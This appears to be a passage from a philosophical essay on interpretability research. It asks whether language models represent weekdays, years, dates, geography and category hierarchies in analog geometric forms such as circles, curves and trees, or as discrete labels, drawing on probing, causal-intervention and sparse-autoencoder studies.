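Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that a language model encodes in a plane or a larger subspace instead of along one direction. They used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation vector from a few directions, called dictionary elements. They grouped the elements that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week formed a ring in calendar order in one group, and the months did the same in another. Mistral 7B has both rings too.

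Two unrelated features plotted against each other can also make a shape. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and dog breeds of the second. They scored 1,000 groups of features in GPT-2 on how hard each was to split in either way. The weekdays ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th.

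The researchers tested whether models use the rings by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would produce, so having the rings doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with them.

They then fitted a circle to the activations for the day in the prompt, moved the point to another day's position, and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. They also tested points across the circle's plane in Mistral, and the results suggested that a point's angle determines the day.

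The position in the plane therefore affects which day the model uses. But these experiments don't show that the model adds two days by rotating the point two-sevenths of the way around a circle. A network that treated the seven positions as labels and looked up "Monday plus two" would respond the same way, because every answer has to be one of the seven days.

### Order and distance on a cycle

Maley's order condition requires contents that increase or decrease, and the days of the week don't, because they form a cycle. If Monday comes before Tuesday, Tuesday before Wednesday, and so on back to Monday, then Monday comes before itself. Numbering the days from 1 to 7, starting on Monday, would make the angle rise with the number, but the starting day is arbitrary and the numbering puts Sunday and Monday at opposite ends.

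A linear readout has the same problem. If Monday is at (1, 0) on a circle of radius one, the first coordinates of the days from Monday to Sunday are 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22 and 0.62, so Tuesday and Sunday have the same value.

A criterion based on distance works better. On a circle of radius 1, the straight line, or chord, between two days that are k days apart has length 2 sin(πk/7).

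| Pair | Difference in number | Days apart on the cycle | Chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 0.868 |
| Monday and Wednesday | 2 | 2 | 1.564 |
| Monday and Thursday | 3 | 3 | 1.950 |
| Monday and Friday | 4 | 3 | 1.950 |
| Monday and Saturday | 5 | 2 | 1.564 |
| Monday and Sunday | 6 | 1 | 0.868 |

The chord between two days gets longer as they get further apart on the cycle, but not in proportion. By the measure used earlier for thermometers, its distortion is 1.34, compared with 1 for distances along the circle itself, which are proportional. Seven unit vectors at right angles to each other would all be 1.41 apart, so the distances between them would not reflect the cycle at all. Maley already counts maps as analog, and by this criterion the week is a kind of map.

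In Engels and colleagues' plots, the days sit at the corners of a heptagon with no points between them. The ring can still be analog, just as a watch is analog even if its hands move in ticks. When they gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Monday", the points lay closer to the next day, while "very early" moved them towards the previous day. They only plotted these points, so we don't know whether the shifts affect the model's answers.

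The ring may come from patterns in text. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), how often two words for times or places occur together depends mainly on how far apart the times or places are. Suppose we make a table of how often weekdays occur together, with 3 for a day with itself, 2 for neighbours, 1 for days two apart and 0 for days three apart. This table can be broken down into a constant and waves around the week. A wave that rises and falls once has a strength (eigenvalue) of 5.05, compared with 0.31 and 0.64 for waves that do so two and three times. The strongest wave has sine and cosine versions, which together give each day a position on a circle. The faster waves, or overtones, bend the circle into more dimensions and make it easier for linear probes to recover coordinates. The paper proves its results for word embeddings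 and finds that the predictions also hold for larger models.

### Distance along a curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a general theory of these shapes. It defines a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between any two. The set could be an interval, a circle or a tree, or a single point if the feature is only ever present or absent.

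Their theory has two main assumptions. One is that each value of a feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the direction changes without jumps as the value changes. An interval then becomes an unbroken curve, and a circle becomes a loop, however bent. The other assumption concerns values that are close together. If u and v are the directions for two such values, written as vectors of length one, and d is the distance between the values, then

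u · v = g(d²)

where g is a smooth function that decreases from 1 as d grows from zero. Since |u − v|² = 2 − 2 u · v for vectors of length one, a small d gives

|u − v| ≈ √(−2g′(0)) × d

where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. Each small change in the value therefore moves the vector by a proportional amount. Adding up the small steps gives their theorem, that lengths along the manifold are proportional to lengths in the feature. The theorem doesn't restrict the straight-line distance between distant values, so a curve can ripple, as the one for character counts does, and still preserve distances along its length.

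Modell and colleagues also suggest that a network would use a curve instead of a straight line because linear readouts can then compute more functions of a value. If the values 0, 1 and 2 lie on a straight line, no weighted sum is high for 1 and low for both 0 and 2. But if the vector holds z² as well as the value z, the next layer can compute 2z − z², which equals 0, 1 and 0 for those three values.

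They tested the theory on the years from 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2. Position along the curve had a rank correlation of over 0.99 with the year, so it meets Maley's order condition. But distances along the curve didn't match the gaps between years, because recent years were too far apart. They then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. This makes the step from 1998 to 1999 nearly six times the step from 1900 to 1901. Distances along the curve had a 0.99 correlation with distances on this scale. For the dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the correlation with cyclic distance was 0.97. The evidence for a circle of hues was weaker.

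The result for years depends on a logarithmic scale chosen after the ordinary one had failed. Newman's problem applies here too, because any curve that keeps the years in order perfectly matches some scale, namely distance along the curve. The match is still interesting because a logarithm is a simple formula, but it would be more convincing if the same formula also fit other models, using their own release dates. For the text embeddings, getting a match also required keeping only a few dimensions, and the dropped dimensions often had clear structure too.

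### Comparing shapes

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, tested seven shapes against each other. Each shape specifies a distance dᵢⱼ for every pair of contents. For example, a semicircle puts the earliest and latest years at opposite ends of a diameter, and clusters put all different categories equally far apart. The method finds a linear map W from the activation vectors to three dimensions that comes as close as possible to those distances. It then measures the mismatch on new examples by the stress,

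S = Σ (|Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ| − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

where xᵢ and xⱼ are two activation vectors. A lower stress means a better fit.

The prompts describe what three people did and when, and then ask about one of them. The table shows which shape fitted best for each kind of question, and in how many of the eight models.

| Content and question | Best shape | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Date: who was first? | Circle | 7 |
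| Date: who was born in a certain season? | Clusters | 8 |
| Date: who was born in a cold month? | Clusters | 4 |
| Time of day: who did it last? | Circle | 7 |
| Time of day: who did it in a certain part of the day? | Clusters | 8 |
| Twentieth-century event: who is oldest? | Semicircle | 6 |
| Duration: whose activity ends first? | Logarithmic line | 8 |
| Frequency: who does it more often? | Logarithmic line | 8 |

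The shape that best fits the activation vectors for the same dates depends on the question. In Llama 3.2 3B, the vectors at the end of the prompt fit a circle when the task is to say who was first, but clusters when the task is to pick out someone born in summer. A model can therefore turn a date into something like a category label when the task requires only a category.

However, the map W can discard most of the vector, so a circle and clusters could both be present in different dimensions. Tiblias and colleagues found that the scores for different shapes were often close, and they suggest that models may represent several geometries at once. The circle for "who was first?" makes this more likely, because 1 January and 31 December are neighbours on the circle but as far apart as two dates can be for that question. The model must use something besides distance on the circle to answer it.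 The logarithmic lines also call for caution, because the durations and frequencies in the prompts were spaced roughly logarithmically.

To test whether Llama uses the subspaces they had found, they added noise to its activations there. Noise in two dimensions made the model's answers worse, while the same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model evidently needs the information in those two dimensions, but noise would also damage information stored as separate labels, so this doesn't show that the model uses the circular arrangement. A close fit to a circle also doesn't guarantee good answers. Dates in Qwen 2.5 3B fit a circle better than those in Llama 3.2 3B, but Qwen answered only 36 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with Llama's 81 per cent.

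### A map or a list of countries?

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models the names of about 40,000 places and 37,500 historical figures. In the largest model, linear probes accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude and about 84 per cent of the variation in year of death. Probes with a hidden layer did only slightly better. For places within New York City, the linear probe accounted for only 36 per cent of the variation in location.

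Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a probe could find a map that the model doesn't have. A model might have only a yes-or-no feature for each country, with the features at right angles to one another. A probe could multiply each country's feature by that country's latitude and add up the results. It would put every city at the centre of its country, but the latitudes would come from the probe's training data. A probe could use the same features to predict each country's telephone code equally well.

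Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes without any places from one country and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to the place's true location than it put the place itself. In the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not at the right distance. A probe could not do even this if the country features were all at right angles to each other. But Gurnee and Tegmark call the evidence weak, because the model could also have yes-or-no features for larger regions.

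Later work suggests that much of the map can be recovered from word associations. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran the same kind of probe on static word vectors, which don't change with context. Averaged vectors for the words in a place's name explained about half the variation in coordinates. Vectors for Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places with the same name, explained 79 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for Llama-2 7B on the same places. Llama's predictions were much more precise, with a median error of 760 km, compared with 2,450 km for the Wikipedia vectors.

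Barenholtz also found that countries account for about 96 per cent of the variation in coordinates. When he removed from Llama's activations everything that a linear function of the country could predict, a new probe explained almost none of the variation. A perfect map would give nearly the same result, because the removal would shift every country's centre to the same point and leave only differences within countries, which make up about 4 per cent of the total. The result therefore doesn't prove that the model has only country labels.

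After the removal, the new probe's predictions still had a correlation of about 0.5 with the true positions of places within each country. Country labels can't explain this, so the model has more detailed information about location, although this finer map is rough and features for regions or cities could account for some of it. Barenholtz found much less order among people who died in the same century, with correlations of at most 0.13.

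Probes trained without one continent could not predict its coordinates from any representation he tested. This counts against a flat map with latitude along one direction and longitude along another, because a probe trained on the other continents could also work on the missing one. It counts less against a globe, because longitude isn't a linear function of position on a sphere and jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific. A fairer test would train probes to predict the three coordinates of a point on the globe. Tiblias and colleagues found that a sphere fitted cities better than a flat map or a cylinder in three models, though the scores were again close.

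There is also some evidence that models use this information. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons whose activity varied with places or dates. When they fixed one of these "time neurons" at different values, Llama-2 7B's prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book came out changed. These vectors may represent the world or only the way people write about it, which is the problem Williams raised about text. Barenholtz's results make this problem more pressing, but the layout can resemble a map under either interpretation.

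### Features that are on or off

Some features, such as whether a text is in Arabic or a picture shows the Eiffel Tower, seem to have no layout. In Modell and colleagues' theory, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength. Each of these features has one fixed direction, and only its strength varies. A set with one member has no distances to preserve, so any direction trivially meets the mirroring criterion.

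The strength could still be analog if it follows a quantity, such as how much of a text is in Arabic. A single feature can also have both a strength and a layout. Engels and colleagues found that the rings usually vary most along an "intensity" direction, which changes the radius. The weekday feature is therefore more like a cone, where distance from the tip represents how strongly a day is present and the angle represents which day it is.

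Categories are also a problem for theories that rely on isomorphism alone. If all the categories in a set are equally different from one another, vectors that are all the same distance apart match their structure exactly. By that standard, a set of arbitrary labels would be as faithful as a map. Maley avoids this result because he also requires magnitudes that rise and fall together, and unordered categories have no magnitudes.

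### Trees made of labels

Categories within categories do have structure to mirror. Tokyo and Osaka are both in Japan, Beijing shares only Eastern Asia with them, and Cairo is on another continent. Suppose a network has an on-off feature for every city, country, region and continent, with all their directions at right angles, and adds up the ones that apply:

Tokyo = Asia + Eastern Asia + Japan + a direction for Tokyo itself

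The vectors for Tokyo and Osaka differ in two directions, so if every direction has length one, their squared distance is 2. It is 4 for Tokyo and Beijing, and 8 for Tokyo and Cairo. These distances equal the number of steps between the cities on the tree of places. A network can therefore represent a tree using only yes-or-no features, so features that look digital can together form a representation whose distances match its content.

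In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for tree-like structure in four language models. For each level of a hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from the vector for a member, such as "Osaka", to the vector for what it belongs to, "Japan". They inverted the map to get a direction for "part of Japan". They trained the maps on some branches, such as Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on others, such as Asia and Africa.

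They measured how often the directions identified the right parent, and how often adding one direction and subtracting another made the model favour a wrong parent they had chosen. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Hierarchy | Right parent identified | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% |
| People | 89% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% |
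| Organisms | 72% | 57% |

Replacing "part of India" with "part of Japan" made the model place the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan, but a similar change failed to make it identify LeBron James as a tennis player. The intervention worked less well in Qwen3 14B, with success rates from 12 to 55 per cent on the examples that all four models answered correctly.

The maps work on new branches, so a rule connects the vectors for members with the vectors for their categories. Random labels would need a separate entry for each pair. On an account that equates digital with lists and analog with rules, the hierarchy is therefore partly analog. But each intervention swaps one category for another, which is how labels behave, and linking each member to its parent doesn't show that distances between vectors match distances on the tree. Some errors also combine categories that a tree would keep apart,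 such as placing the Chinese city of Leping in India but also in Eastern Asia. This suggests that the model's levels, or at least the directions recovered from them, are partly separate.

Sakata and colleagues also report that the five hierarchies have similar shapes, even though their directions mostly lie in different subspaces. These shapes were much less similar to those of nouns from ordinary texts. But the researchers passed the hierarchical concepts through their learned maps and took the nouns directly from the model, so some of the difference may come from the processing. As with two models, similarity between two hierarchies doesn't show that either matches a tree.

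### Does a sparse autoencoder find units or cut up a curve?

A sparse autoencoder would break activation vectors into separate entries even if the vectors lay on a smooth circle, so separate entries alone aren't direct evidence of discrete features. An autoencoder's entries can't be negative, so it could cover the weekday plane with four dictionary elements, pointing right, up, left and down. Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78), would then need two active entries. With seven elements, one for each day, every day would need only one. Training penalises active entries, so it favours the seven elements, as Engels and colleagues argue for circles in general.

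A point for "very late on Monday", at 20 degrees, would be 0.67 times the Monday element plus 0.44 times the Tuesday element. A larger autoencoder might give it its own element. The number of elements therefore depends partly on the size of the autoencoder and the strength of the penalty. Modell and colleagues conjecture that this explains much of feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder divides one feature into several narrower ones. They didn't test the conjecture, but the ten overlapping features for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit it well.

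Gurnee and Tegmark similarly conjecture that a model represents a location as a combination of the nearest points on a mesh, with coarse points for large regions and finer ones for smaller areas. An autoencoder might then find a feature for "in France" that looks like a label but is also part of a map.

To tell labels from tiles, researchers can check how the elements behave together. Labels for dog breeds would never be active at once, whereas neighbouring tiles should overlap, with relative strengths that change gradually from one tile to the next. Researchers can also test whether the model uses the whole surface. Engels and colleagues took the weekday plane from a group of elements in layer 8 of Mistral and used it to change activations in layer 6, which shifted the model's answers strongly. A circle fitted directly to layer 8 had almost no effect when used in layer 6. This is some evidence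 that the model works with the plane rather than the separate elements. But they found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.
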